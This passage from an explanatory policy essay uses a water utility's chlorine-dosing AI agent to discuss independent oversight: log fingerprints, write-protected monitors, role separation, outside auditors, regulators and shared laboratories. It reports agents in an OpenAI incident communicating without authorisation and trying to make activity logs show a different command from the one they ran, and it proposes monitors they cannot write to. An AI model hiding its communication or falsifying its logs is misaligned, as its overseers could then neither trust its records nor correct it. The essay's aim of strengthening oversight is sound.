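OpenAI had complete access to the models, test environment and records involved in its Hugging Face incident, but its first account of the incident was still inaccurate. Lu and Bengio report that an OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication in late May 2026 but did not see how significant it was. The broader investigation began on 19 July. Later investigations by OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed that the incident had begun earlier and involved many more agents than OpenAI first reported.

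A water utility has less expertise and is just as tempted to judge its own work favorably. It may also write the standard it judges itself by. If it decides to tolerate one harmful overdose in 100 years instead of one in 1,000 years, its cap needs only a tenth as many tests. The people who drink the water, or a regulator acting for them, should set the tolerable rate.

The logs pose a similar problem, because the operator's signature on a record proves only that someone with the operator's key approved it. A manager who wanted to hide a dose of 9 mg/L could rebuild the log without it and sign the new version. The utility could prevent this by sending the regulator a fingerprint of the log every night, since any later change would produce a different fingerprint. This costs almost nothing and reveals no confidential data, but it does not catch a dose that the software never recorded. To detect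 one, the regulator would need readings directly from a separate chlorine sensor.

The agent may also tamper with the record. According to Lu and Bengio, the OpenAI agents worked out how to make an activity log show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. They suggest using a monitor that the agent cannot write to, which would receive a one-way copy of the agent's actions and report to people by a separate route. The utility's approval program could send that copy.

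If the vendor hosts the model and keeps the utility's prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, an investigator can compare them with the utility's own log. A utility that hosts the model itself has no second record unless it creates one. Neither company designed the vendor's record as a safeguard, and it no longer provides an independent check when the customer stores both copies in its own account.

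Dividing responsibilities inside the organisation can help. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies that develop general-purpose models should allocate risk ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. At the utility, the plant manager could own the risk, the water quality manager could monitor it, an internal auditor could check the safety case, and the board could oversee them. The plant manager, whose budget benefits from the agent, would then not be the one who declares it safe. But all of them would still work for the utility, and in a small utility one person might hold two of these roles.

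At the Alligin and Herricks waterworks in Scotland, staff had weakened automatic shutdowns that were entirely under local control. After chlorine dosing failed, the drinking water regulator investigated and published its findings. The regulator's independence mattered more than the location of the equipment, though finding the altered settings before the failure would have been better.

### Outside assessors, regulators and shared laboratories

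An outside assessor the utility chooses and pays is not fully independent, because it may lose clients if it often fails their systems. Model testing has the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that AI safety claims still rely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

American policy has so far kept that arrangement. The leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely focused on measures such as internal and external audits. A White House group, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, though the developers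 still pick the auditors.

The Federation's proposal would separate choosing an auditor from paying for one. A clearinghouse under government oversight would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Paying the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that feared a bad result might stay out unless a law or a large customer required it to take part. Utilities could apply pressure by buying only from vendors audited through the clearinghouse.

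Auditors also need enough access to find problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, while two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. An evaluator inside the company could examine the training tasks and internal test results that the utility's safety case lacks. But evaluators who stay for years may come to see the company's problems as its staff do, so they should rotate.

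Access to a system does not help auditors much without good methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, warns that the blueprint's third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. This is less of an obstacle for the pump, because engineers have tested cut-offs for decades, than for tasks such as checking whether a model contains a hidden trigger.

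Unlike a private assessor, a regulator can demand records, inspect without an invitation and order the agent switched off. But a drinking water regulator may have no staff who can evaluate an LLM, and an AI authority may lack expertise in chlorination.

Shared laboratories could ease the shortage of staff. Suppose a country has 1,000 utilities, and their models change four times a year. If an assessor spent 20 working days at every utility after every change, the country would need about 360 assessors. If the utilities used only ten different models, a shared laboratory could spend 100 days testing each new version, which would take 18 people. Local assessors could then spend five days a year at each utility checking the cap, the wiring and the logs, which would take another 23 people.

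The laboratory and the plant would have to use the same version names and fingerprints, or the laboratory's report might describe a different model from the one at the plant. They would also have to agree on who tests what, because a laboratory can check whether a model misreads decimal commas, but only someone at the plant can find out that the flow meter reads double.

A shared laboratory concentrates risk as well as expertise, because a flaw it misses could reach every utility that uses the model. The country could use some of the staff time it saved to run a second laboratory, which would test the same versions without seeing the first one's results.
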